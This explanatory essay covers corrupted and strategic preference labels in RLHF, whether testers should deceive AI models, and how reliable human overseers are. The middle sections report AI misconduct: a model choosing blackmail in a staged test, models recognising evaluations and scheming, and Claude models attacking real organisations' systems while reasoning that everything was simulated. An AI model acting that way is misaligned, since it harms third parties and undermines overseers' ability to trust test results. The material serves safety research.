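More labels don't help when the false ones all favour the same answer. Suppose that honest labellers prefer answer A to answer B 70 per cent of the time, but 30 per cent of all labellers always choose B, perhaps because it recommends a product they want to promote. On average, 51 per cent of labellers will then choose B, however many there are.

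| What 30% of labellers do | Share of labels for A | Inferred reward of A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Click at random | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Always choose B | 0.49 | −0.04 |

In the last row, B comes out ahead of A, and extra labels would only make the developer more confident that people prefer B. The order reverses because the errors of labellers who always choose B all favour B. These labellers also give more wrong labels than random clickers (21 in every 100 labels, against 15), but that alone wouldn't reverse the order. If random errors flipped 21 labels in every 100, A would still get about 62 per cent.

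Developers can turn some biases into random noise. If some labellers always click the answer on the left, shuffling the positions makes their labels roughly random, but it doesn't help with labellers who always pick the longer answer. People who deliberately plant false data can do more harm than the same number of careless labellers, because they can choose where to concentrate their false data.

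Shared errors can also arise without dishonesty. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether working conditions change how labellers judge, and whether that change carries over into the reward model. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that such inconsistencies may not average out, however many judgements a developer combines.

### Experiments with corrupted labels

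In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters on a public dataset of human comparisons, after randomly swapping between 0 and 50 per cent of the labels. Wu measured the average difference in reward between the answers people chose and those they rejected. For the smaller model, this difference halved when about 16 per cent of the labels were swapped, compared with about 33 per cent for the larger one.

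The flip formula predicts that any reward difference will halve by the time the flip rate reaches 25 per cent, so the larger model held up better than predicted. Perhaps its training did not fit all the wrong labels exactly.

Accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model picks the same answer as a human, was a poor measure of the damage. With 10 per cent of labels wrong, it fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30 per cent wrong, the smaller model was still right more than 61 per cent of the time, although its reward difference had halved at a much lower error rate. The arithmetic predicts this, since random flips shrink the differences between rewards long before they change which answer scores higher.

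The results in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) look milder than Wu's, but the two experiments count noise differently. Wu reversed labels, so swapping half of them left no information. *Beyond Binary Preferences* replaced labels with arbitrary ones, some of which would still have been right by chance. With half of the labels arbitrary, average accuracy on the RewardBench test fell from 84.3 to 75.7 per cent. With all of them arbitrary, it was 53.2 per cent, close to guessing. Errors that shifted ratings along the scale did much less harm, and accuracy stayed between 80.8 and 84.6 per cent.

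The damage also depends on which comparisons are mislabelled. Wu swapped 30 per cent of labels, choosing either the clearest comparisons or the closest calls. Swapping the clearest left the reward signal largely intact, while swapping the closest nearly destroyed it. The smaller model's preferences flipped on 40 per cent of pairs after the close-call swaps and 23 per cent after the clear ones. Randomly swapping half of all labels flipped its preferences on 44 per cent.

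Labellers are most likely to make mistakes on close calls. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts typically produce more disagreement. It also warns that later training can amplify a reward model's errors, as the language model learns to produce whatever the reward model wrongly scores highly.

To test whether worse reward models lead to worse answers, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to pick the best one. Wu then graded the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels. The picks from the reward model trained with half the labels swapped were no better than random. But that model gave its own picks higher scores when it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement. Because the grader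 was trained on the same dataset, the test measures how far the picks departed from the grader's standard, not how much people would have disliked them.

Wu could detect even 10 per cent corruption with statistical tests, but these require training several models or a set of labels known to be clean, which developers often lack. Wu also describes a real case in which a scoring bug put the wrong answer first in nearly half of the examples in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of ratings. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset was released.

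Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on comparisons. This method is also vulnerable to false feedback. In the experiments in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), accuracy fell sharply as the share of flipped preferences rose, and direct preference optimisation was among the most sensitive methods.

### Correcting for random errors

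A developer who knows the flip rate can reverse its effect on average:

true share = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

With an observed share of 0.82 and a flip rate of 0.1, this correction gives back the original 0.9. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a correction of this kind into training. Developers rarely know the flip rate, so they must try different values to see which works best. The paper reports that its method outperforms earlier ones on several datasets.

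The correction works partly by giving almost no influence to the labels that contradict the reward model most strongly, because they are probably mistakes. In ordinary training, these labels have the most influence. But a sincere minority's labels would also contradict the reward model strongly, so the method may discard them too.

Wang, Liu and colleagues prove that overestimating the flip rate does no harm, but they assume that one answer in every pair is truly preferred with certainty. When people really disagree, an overestimate makes the majority look larger than it is. In the example above, assuming a flip rate of 0.15 instead of 0.1 would give an estimated share of 0.96, when the true share is 0.9.

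The correction can also make a shared bias slightly worse. Suppose the developer mistakes the 30 per cent of labellers who always choose B for random clickers, and so assumes a flip rate of 0.15. The formula then moves A's share from 0.49 to 0.486, further from the 0.70 that honest labels would give.

### When labellers try to steer the result

Unlike labellers who click at random, those who misreport strategically care what the system learns and can adjust their answers to how the developer combines labellers' responses.

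Suppose three labellers rate how cautious a chatbot should be on a scale from 1 to 10. They want 4, 5 and 9, and the developer uses the mean, which is 6 if all three are honest. If the third labeller reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 6.33, closer to the 9 they want. If the developer used the median, the middle value, the result would stay at 5. Nobody would then gain by lying, because the third labeller could only lower the median, by reporting less than 5, the first could only raise it, by reporting more than 5, and the second already has the result they want.

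Using the mean would encourage the others to exaggerate too. The first labeller would report 1, and the second could then report 4 to bring the mean back to 5. The chatbot would end up as cautious as it would be under the median, but all three ratings would be false.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend this problem to training on comparisons. They call a training method strategyproof if honesty is always a labeller's best policy, whatever the others report. Formally, for each labeller i:

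expected value to i if i is honest ≥ expected value to i if i misreports

The value here is how well the finished model suits labeller i's real tastes. A labeller misreports by answering the comparisons as if they had different tastes.

They show that two existing methods for learning from people with different tastes are not strategyproof. One of their examples has two labellers and two abstract features, called brevity and warmth here. The first labeller cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth.

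| Style of answer | Brevity | Warmth | Real total value | Total value after the first labeller misreports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If both labellers are honest, the developer chooses style A, which is worth 0.5 to each labeller. But the first labeller can pretend to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity. Style A then seems worthless to that labeller (0.5 − 0.5), so the developer chooses B. The first labeller gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the second gets 0 instead of 0.5.

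Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which one strategic labeller destroys almost all of the value. Everyone else mildly prefers one answer, while the strategic labeller slightly prefers another that is rich in a feature nobody cares about. By pretending to care intensely about that feature, the strategic labeller outweighs all the others combined.

This example is a worst case for a method that estimates each labeller's tastes separately and then adds them up. When a developer trains one reward model on everyone's comparisons, a labeller who supplies one in a thousand of them should have much less influence. The example proves that severe damage is possible, but not that it is likely.

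### The price of making honesty pay

Making training strategyproof, so that labellers can't gain by misreporting their preferences, can make the resulting model worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the achievable value, where k is the number of labellers.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. Under this theorem, a voting rule that can elect any of three or more options is either open to strategic voting or always follows one fixed voter. Suppose nine of ten labellers value answer A at 1 and answer B at about 0, while the tenth values B at 1 and A at very slightly less. A method that always follows the tenth labeller picks B, with a total value of about 1, when A would have been worth almost 10.

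The median avoids this problem in the caution example because each person wants a point on a single scale and likes the result less the further it is from that point. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the idea to models with many features. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Estimate from each labeller's comparisons how much they value each feature.
2. Calculate a margin of error around each estimate.
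3. For each feature, find the median across labellers, allowing for every value within the margins.
4. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

This method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can leave labellers with a small incentive to lie. The most a labeller can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeller. Four times as many comparisons would halve this maximum gain.

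The upper limit on the gap between the finished model and the best possible one grows with √(d/k) + k√(d/n), where k is the number of labellers and n is the number of comparisons from each. Adding labellers reduces the first term but increases the second. A developer who doubles the number of labellers needs four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second term the same.

These guarantees rest on strong assumptions. Each labeller's reward must be a weighted sum of known features. The comparisons must also cover the whole range of things the model might do, since a misreport could push it in any direction. The developer must also be able to adjust each feature without affecting the others, which seems unrealistic for language models because an answer can't easily become much more detailed without becoming longer. Kleine Buening and colleagues support the method with proofs, not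 tests on real labellers.

Even if its assumptions held, a strategyproof method would deter only labellers who want to influence the model. It gives people who click without reading to save time no reason to stop.

### Filtering people as well as messages

Developers can try to remove careless or hostile contributors before training. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested this on a small model that learned to tell safe messages from offensive ones. They simulated users who each contributed about ten labelled messages, and made half of these users "trolls".

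Three filters compared each label with the prediction of a model trained on other parts of the data. One removed any message whose label differed from the prediction. Another removed everything from a user whose labels differed too often. The third did both, removing the worst users first and then individual messages from the rest.

A person's whole record can reveal more than any one label. Suppose the model wrongly disputes 10 per cent of honest labels. A single disputed label is then weak evidence of dishonesty, but the model would dispute five or more of an honest user's ten labels only about once in 600 cases.

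| Error rate of the final model | Trolls who flip 80% of labels | Trolls who label at random 80% of the time | Trolls who mark subtly offensive messages as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Filter messages | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Filter users | 23% | 13% | 38% |
| Filter both | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Remove trolls' data perfectly | 8% | 6% | 5% |

The combined filter removed most of the damage from trolls who flipped their labels. Filtering users alone worked less well because it also threw away some correct labels that these trolls gave. When there were no trolls, the combined filter raised the error rate from 4 to 5 per cent, presumably because it discarded some honest labels.

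All the filters made things worse when trolls submitted only subtly offensive messages and marked them as safe. Nobody had labelled similar messages correctly, so the model had no good examples to learn from and could not detect the false labels.

Ju and colleagues also tested their approach on 527 messages that people had sent to Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. Again, considering a user's other messages helped identify poor ones. But this test measured the quality of the messages, not the honesty of users' ratings.

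### Hidden questions and bonuses

A company can also give its paid labellers a reason to be careful. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study a system in which the company hides questions with known answers among the ordinary ones and pays a bonus to labellers who do well on them. They argue that these "golden questions" need clear answers and must look like the other questions.

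They used an existing reward model to find suitable questions, picking the comparisons it was most certain about. In most of the six datasets they checked, the model's choice matched the human label for more than 90 per cent of the most certain tenth of comparisons.

In a test with 90 people on Prolific, participants who got all the golden questions right were also more accurate on the ordinary ones. The accuracy gap between them and participants who missed at least one was larger than with conventional attention checks, such as "Please select the first option", which are easy to spot. This suggests that golden questions can identify careful labellers, but it doesn't show that a bonus makes careless ones more careful.

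Labellers who earn a bonus for reaching a fixed score may do only enough to pass. Adding hidden check questions makes the test more reliable, so they can safely aim closer to the pass mark. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this bonus with a contract under which pay rises steadily with the score. It measures how far each contract leaves the company from the ideal case, in which it could observe effort directly. With n checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the fixed bonus and 1/n for steadily rising pay. Going from 25 checks to 100 would cut the first shortfall to about 42 per cent of its original size and the second to 25 per cent. These figures come from long-run rates in a mathematical model, so a real company's savings could be different.

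Labellers may also learn to recognise the hidden golden questions if there are too few of them. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred. A more basic weakness is that golden questions need clear answers, but Wu found that wrong labels do the most harm on close calls. A labeller who reads carefully when the answer is obvious and guesses when it isn't would pass. Someone who copies a chatbot might also pass, since questions that are easy for a reward model are probably easy for a chatbot too.

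### Experts, repeats and explanations

When two answers are about equally good, a careful labeller and someone clicking at random produce similar data, so close calls are difficult to check by any method. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that on three of four datasets, an expert would have to review 100 to 500 labels per person to tell fully careful labellers from less careful ones with reasonable confidence. A company that could afford that many reviews might as well have the experts do the labelling.

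They suggest showing labellers some of the same comparisons twice. If a labeller is careful on a share c of comparisons and clicks at random on the rest, the chance of getting the same answer both times is:

chance of a match = 1/2 + c(1 − d)/2

The term d allows for careful people changing their minds. If d is 0.1, someone who is always careful gives matching answers 95 per cent of the time, and someone who is careful on 80 per cent of comparisons gives them 86 per cent of the time.

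Checking labellers by repeating questions is fairer to those with minority views than expert review is, because labellers only have to agree with themselves. But a labeller could get a perfect score by always picking the longer answer without reading either one, or by consistently favouring a particular product.

The method also depends on honest people having stable preferences, which Wu found reason to doubt. In another experiment, 50 people chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. Four times per person, Wu secretly showed them the answer they had rejected and described it as their choice. They failed to notice 91 per cent of the time, and many then praised the rejected answer. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that a label reflects what the labeller believed. If preferences are this unstable, repeating questions may also make some honest labellers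 look careless.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores labellers by comparing their answers with those of other labellers, so it doesn't require the right answers. Rewarding agreement alone would not work, because if only 5 per cent of messages are toxic, someone who marks everything "not toxic" will agree with accurate labellers 95 per cent of the time.

One form of peer prediction scores labellers by how often their answers match on the same question, minus how often they match on different questions. If 5 per cent of messages are toxic, two perfectly accurate labellers would always agree on the same message, but their labels for two different messages would match 90.5 per cent of the time by chance, so their score would be 0.095. Someone who marks everything "not toxic" would match an accurate labeller 95 per cent of the time in both cases and score zero. The method therefore rewards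 agreement only if it depends on the question.

Chatbots create a problem for this method because two labellers who copy the same chatbot will agree closely on each question, and their agreement looks informative. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) address this by having the company get a language model to label the questions too, then comparing labellers only across questions to which the model gave the same answer. Among the questions it labelled "A is better", two people who copied it exactly would both answer A every time. They would agree as often on different questions as on the same one, so they would score zero.

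Zhang and colleagues tested their method on data that included 10,461 comparisons of AI answers. They replaced some of the real labellers with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or usually gave the most common answer. They calculated how often a randomly chosen real labeller would score higher than a randomly chosen cheat. A perfect method would achieve 100 per cent and guessing 50.

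| Method | Average | Threshold for the worst tenth of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 65% | 40% |
| Ordinary peer prediction | 70% | 43% |
| Estimating each labeller's error rate | 68% | 41% |
| Agreement that differs from the language model | 70% | 45% |
| Peer prediction adjusted for the language model | 85% | 77% |

The new method's advantage over the best alternative was much smaller, only one or two percentage points, on three sets of labels for hateful, offensive and toxic comments. Even on the comparison data, a cheat would outscore a real labeller about 15 per cent of the time. Some real labellers scored below the average cheat, either because their questions were hard or because they had also cheated. Cutting the pay of everyone with a low score would therefore punish some honest people.

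The method works best when the company uses the same language model as the cheats. With a different one, the cheats' answers often remained too closely related to other people's. The method is also less reliable against someone who thinks about each question and then mixes their own view with the chatbot's. The experiment used older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the method could reward the wrong answers if language models became much better than people at the task. Because the cheats were simulated, the results don't show whether paying by score would make real labellers more honest.

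### Sincere minorities and shared bias

Most of these methods judge a labeller against a reference, such as a model's prediction, a known answer or other people's labels. Someone with an unusual but sincere opinion can therefore fail for the same reason as someone who clicks at random. If most labellers prefer formal answers, those who prefer informal ones will often disagree with both the reward model and their peers. Filtering them out would make the data look cleaner but remove real information about what people want.

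A shared bias creates the opposite problem, because the reference may contain it too. If tired labellers all start choosing the longer answer, they will agree with one another and with a model trained on their labels.

The 30 per cent of labellers who always choose B would be hard to catch. They would pass hidden test questions on other subjects and answer repeated questions consistently. Peer prediction would reward them for agreeing with each other. Since B now has 51 per cent of the labels, even the median would favour B, and a filter based on the reward model's predictions would flag more of the honest labellers' choices than theirs.

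The labels would be identical if those 30 per cent sincerely preferred B. To tell whether they did, the developer would need information from outside the labels, such as whether the labellers had a financial interest in the product B recommends.

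## Should testers lie to the models they test?

Testers probably have to keep giving models false scenarios, because some dangerous behaviour is unsafe to test in real situations. But models increasingly recognise tests, sometimes treat real situations as invented ones, and may have little reason to believe a developer who later needs their trust. Developers can reduce these problems by warning models that some of what they see will be false, and by making sure that a few kinds of statement are always true.

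### Why testers invent scenarios

A tester might tell a refund chatbot the same lie about a lost parcel that a dishonest customer would. The customer wants to keep the money, but the tester has the shop's permission and wants to find out, before real customers take advantage of the chatbot, whether it checks the claim.

Invented scenarios matter most when the real thing would hurt someone. A developer testing whether a model would blackmail people can't give it a real victim. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used a staged dilemma, so when Claude 4 chose blackmail, the company could look for the cause without anyone having been blackmailed. In a post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic concludes that the main cause was gaps in its safety training, which had not taught the model how to behave in such situations.

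In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden describes other reasons to give models false information. Developers might keep a model uncertain about the safety measures around it, or train it on wrong instructions for making weapons so that criminals can't learn the right ones from it. Finnveden thinks these practices and red-teaming need not ruin a developer's credibility. The developer could tell the model that some of what it has seen on these subjects is false, without saying which parts. Companies do something similar when they warn staff to expect fake phishing emails but don't tell them which emails are fake.

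Behavioural research is harder to reconcile with trust. Researchers learn how a model generalises from its training by putting it in a wide range of situations, some absurd. A model that expects made-up situations of every kind has reason to doubt any situation, including the real ones.

### Models that recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations. They then asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether somebody wanted to get a practical task done or to measure the model's performance. A transcript's score was the share of answers classifying it as a test.

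Li and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family. Their study builds on Needham and colleagues (2025), who found scores of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on tasks where the model acted as an agent. The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so the figures don't show whether recognition has improved.

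These scores show what models can do when someone asks them directly. Models also suggest unprompted that they might be in a test. According to Li and colleagues, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report released with the model, reports that such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often understood what an alignment test was for.

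A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six models they examined, with an AUROC above 0.7.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they state that they are being tested. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which changing the internal activity linked to test recognition also changed safety-related behaviour. A model might behave better because someone is checking, or worse because nothing real seems to be at stake, so testers who see signs of recognition can't be sure what a good or bad result means. *A Calibrated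 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

Testers can make a test harder to recognize by inventing less of it. Williams and colleagues (2025) proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last reply, and having the model under test write a new one, so that the user's words are genuine. But when Li and colleagues tried this, the style of the model that wrote the original replies still affected how test-like a conversation seemed, even after they replaced the last nine messages. The method also can't show how a model would handle a danger that has never come up in real use.

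Models also mistake real use for tests. In one part of their study, Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding conversations, and the models called them tests in about half of their answers. The questions may have suggested this by mentioning evaluation. Still, a model that so often mistakes real work for a test could be dangerous if it is also less careful when it thinks it is being tested.

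### When a model expects fiction

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Nobody had lied, because the testers also thought the models were offline. The incidents are still relevant to deception because the models encountered strong evidence that contradicted what the testers had told them.

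In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures and suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It has since withdrawn that explanation, saying it relied too heavily on what the models stated in their reasoning. It now concludes that the models showed two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing) and recklessness (pursuing a task even when this could cause harm).

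The company's main evidence of bias concerns Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. Researchers showed other copies of the model the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the rest of the task. These copies were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. The researchers also re-ran parts of the incident with edits that made the surroundings look more real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

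Expecting fiction therefore can't be the whole explanation. The claim that everything was simulated may have been partly an excuse, like the belief that nobody would receive a machine's money, which people in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment seemed to favour. The explanation fits the incident with Claude Opus 4.7 even less well, because that model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

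Many of Anthropic's training tasks take place in simulations, which Anthropic suggests could bias its models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are uncertain. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that a website or application was simulated. This became less common as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have steadily rewarded it. Anthropic found no single root cause for the behaviour.

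Anthropic then built a simulated version of the scenario to compare its models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In each of those runs, the model had expressed the belief that something about the situation was fake. This time it was correct, so the results can't show how often the newer models would do the same in a real system. A more convincing simulation might help, but if a model saw through it, testers would be left with the same doubt.

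Developers can also keep using simulations but teach models to respect limits inside them. Some of Anthropic's training tasks are deliberately impossible, and a model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. A version of Mythos 5 trained with more tasks of this general kind averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released version.

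### When a developer needs to be believed

A developer might offer a model extra computing time to spend as it likes, in return for revealing that its goals differ from the developer's. If the developer has staged many similar offers, the model has good reason to expect that the reward will never come, and the developer could lose information it badly needs. Finnveden lists other occasions when trust might matter, such as asking a model to show its full abilities in a test or asking whether it consents to how people are using it.

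*Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models. In it, Anthropic says it cares about being honest with Claude, but is still working out how to balance this against other needs, including testing Claude in artificial scenarios that "would be dangerous or infeasible to test for real". At the least, it hopes to help Claude "trust us when it counts". The document doesn't specify which occasions count, so a model couldn't use this passage to tell whether a particular statement is true.

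Finnveden proposes more definite rules. Under the first, developers would never lie to models about the kinds of deal they may one day want to make honestly, or stage fake versions of those deals. The second would reserve a piece of text, an "honesty string", for true statements. The developer would teach models what the string means, block it from ordinary users' messages, and include it only with statements that someone had checked. Testers could still invent scenarios as long as they left the string out.

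Finnveden's third proposal is that a developer promise to compensate a model for any harm, by the model's own standards, that it suffers as a result of helping people, especially if someone deceived it. A model that believed this promise could act as though an offer were honest even if it wasn't sure. The developer would have to keep copies of its models, and ideally records of what they were told, so that someone could later work out what the developer owed them.

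Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules a company could adopt. The company would put a tag at each end of any statement it guarantees. Only designated administrators could use the tags, and a compliance officer would review every use and publish a report each quarter.

As an exception, the draft lets red-teamers put lies between the tags if a model has to withstand any possible input, but the company must first train that model not to trust the tags. For each model, a developer would have to choose between testing it on any possible input and being able to make it promises it can believe. Finnveden expects few models to need both.

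The ban on fake deals is harder to apply because, as Finnveden admits, its boundary is vague. In one experiment from the "sleeper agents" study, researchers offered a model something close to such a deal and did not follow through even when the model confessed. Finnveden would advise against repeating it. Ryan Greenblatt later offered Claude a deal to reveal its misalignment and kept the main commitments, which Finnveden considers a good precedent. But the instructions in that case contained false statements about how Anthropic trains its models. Finnveden suggests adding a notice that other information may be inaccurate but the company will keep these specific promises.

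### Can a model tell a real promise from a fake one?

A developer chooses what a model learns from and controls much of what it sees afterwards. The developer could invent an honesty policy, write years of fake discussion about it, and train the model to trust the wrong tags. The model might therefore be unable to distinguish a sincere promise from another test.

Forethought accepts that a company could fake the evidence, but thinks advanced models may be able to tell real internet discussions from synthetic ones, or may judge that a company is unlikely to bother faking them. This is one reason to adopt a policy early and publicly, so that outsiders discuss it and their discussions end up in later training data. Finnveden adds that a developer could show a model a large body of internal messages and records of promises kept, which would also be hard to fake convincingly.

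Finnveden also considers a cryptographic key, which would let a developer prove its identity mathematically. But a language model would probably need an outside tool to check the key, and the developer could tamper with that tool.

These replies make deception harder but don't rule it out. They also depend on the model's ability to tell genuine internet discussions from fabricated ones, and a model that can do that can probably also spot an invented company's email, which would undermine testing. The developer wants the model to recognize a fake promise but not a fake scenario. A general warning that some scenarios are false eases this conflict, because the developer no longer depends on the model believing every scenario.

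Compensation doesn't avoid the problem either, since the model has to believe that the developer will pay. Saved records would help only if the developer, or whoever later controls the records, still wanted to honour the promise. Finnveden also notes that payment in the distant future wouldn't influence a model that cares only about the coming year.

### Does lying to an AI wrong anyone?

A lie can wrong a model only if the model has interests that the lie could harm. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, thinks models have none, and writes in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer". Anthropic is uncertain whether Claude has wellbeing, and acknowledges that experiments on Claude raise questions about what sort of consent it could give.

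Even if models have interests, some deception in tests might be acceptable. Finnveden thinks a company can fairly use hidden tests to check whether models keep their side of a deal, provided it also offers them honest negotiation and compensation. Begging a model to trust one's good intentions and then immediately betraying it would be much harder to defend.

Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy has banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, as Goa (2026) reports in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*. The ban is meant for extreme cases with no discernible purpose. It exempts model testing and research as a whole, which leaves open how far a tester may go. The ban concerns cruelty rather than deception, but it draws a similar line between harsh treatment that serves a purpose and harsh treatment that serves none.

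Suleyman objects to the whole approach, arguing that a model trained to think it may be conscious, and may deserve rights, could become impossible to control. His objection applies more strongly to compensation, which tells a model that it has interests people should protect, than to honesty tags. Even a developer certain that models feel nothing could want a reliable way to tell a model that the system it is working with is real.

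A false statement to a model can also wrong people, whatever the model's moral status. The organisations whose systems Claude entered had no part in the exercise. A tester who tells a model that its actions can't hurt anyone should therefore make sure this is true.

Wilkinson has argued that lying to an AI may also affect the liar. If people get used to deceiving machines, they might become more willing to deceive one another. The Zurich coin-toss experiments provide a weak hint of this, because people who called an experimenter after reporting to an online form cheated more than people who only called.

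But the researchers did not design that comparison to test for a habit, and the gap could have other causes, such as honest people dropping out. A proper test would randomly assign people to report first to a machine or to a person, then have everyone report to a person.

Even a clear result might not apply to testers, because the participants could earn money by lying and had no permission to lie. A red-teamer who plays a fraudster is more like an actor, since the employer has approved the role and colleagues know which statements are false. The argument seems more worrying for someone who regularly cheats a shop's chatbot and keeps the money.

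### Labelling staged conversations

Red-team conversations can distort training data if a developer mixes them with ordinary ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers wrote 5 per cent of a shop's conversations, and that the customer's story is false in 80 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the rest. In the combined data, 5.9 per cent of stories are false (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.02), almost three times the rate among real customers. A chatbot trained on all of these conversations might treat honest customers with too much suspicion.

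The developer therefore needs to record that a tester wrote the conversation and which statements were false. It should also record which systems the model could actually reach, and check this directly instead of copying it from the instructions, which were wrong in Anthropic's incidents. Forethought wants companies to keep the prompts and context whenever they deceive a model, so that they can compensate the model later. The same records would let a developer exclude staged conversations when estimating how ordinary customers behave.

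These labels should probably be kept out of the text the model sees. If every staged conversation in training began with a visible marker, the model could learn to behave differently when the marker was there. Its good behaviour in marked conversations would then be weak evidence of how it treats real customers.

Testers' ratings need separate handling because a tester may praise a harmful answer to see how far the model will go, and a reward model trained on that praise would favour harmful answers. Someone who knows the scenario was staged should rate the answer again, judging it by the information available to the model at the time. If labellers excuse a reckless act because the victim was invented, they teach the model that harm doesn't matter whenever a situation looks like a test.

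## How reliable are the people who oversee AI?

People who oversee AI systems often approve things they should stop. In recent tests, software testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and doctors missed about two thirds of the faulty AI-drafted messages. Inattention probably explains more of this than dishonesty, but none of the tests measured dishonesty. Other experiments show that many people will have a machine cheat for them, especially if they don't have to explicitly tell it to cheat.

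Human oversight works only if overseers ask the system for the right things and report truthfully what they find. Suppose an AI agent submits a change to a shop's payment software that would charge some customers twice. An overseer who can't follow the code might study it for an hour and approve it. A more skilled overseer might approve it without looking. A dishonest one might see the fault and approve the change anyway, because their bonus depends on launching this week. All three approvals would look the same in the record, but they need different remedies. Clearer information would help the overseer who can't follow the code, and a reason to read the code would help the one who didn't look. The dishonest overseer already knows about the fault, so the firm needs to remove the bonus or have someone else check.

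An inattentive reviewer is being dishonest if they knowingly approve work they haven't read, but not if their mind wanders halfway through a long file.

### Asking a machine to cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants to test whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Nature published the results in 2025, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development summarises them in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. Participants saw die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple program to report for them.

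| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the program what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| They chose the program's training data | about half |
| They set a goal for the program | 12–16% |

People who chose training data could pick the reports of an honest player, one who sometimes cheated, or one who always claimed a six. People who set a goal used a seven-point scale from maximising accuracy to maximising profit.

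The figure for goals may exaggerate deliberate cheating. If only the accuracy end of the scale counted as honest, someone who picked one of the seven points at random would be counted as honest 14 per cent of the time, which is about what the researchers found. But between a third and a half of those who cheated did so as much as possible, so many of them were not choosing at random.

These participants used the program to deceive the researchers who paid them, rather than deceiving the program itself. The result still matters for oversight because overseers also give instructions to AI systems. A manager might tell a refund chatbot to keep costs as low as possible without telling it to refuse valid claims. If it refuses them anyway, the manager benefits and so has a reason not to look closely.

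When people had to write instructions in ordinary language, they asked for little more cheating from AI than from other people. Petrova (2025), in *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI*, reports no significant difference in the die-roll task and slightly more intended cheating through machines in a tax-paying game.

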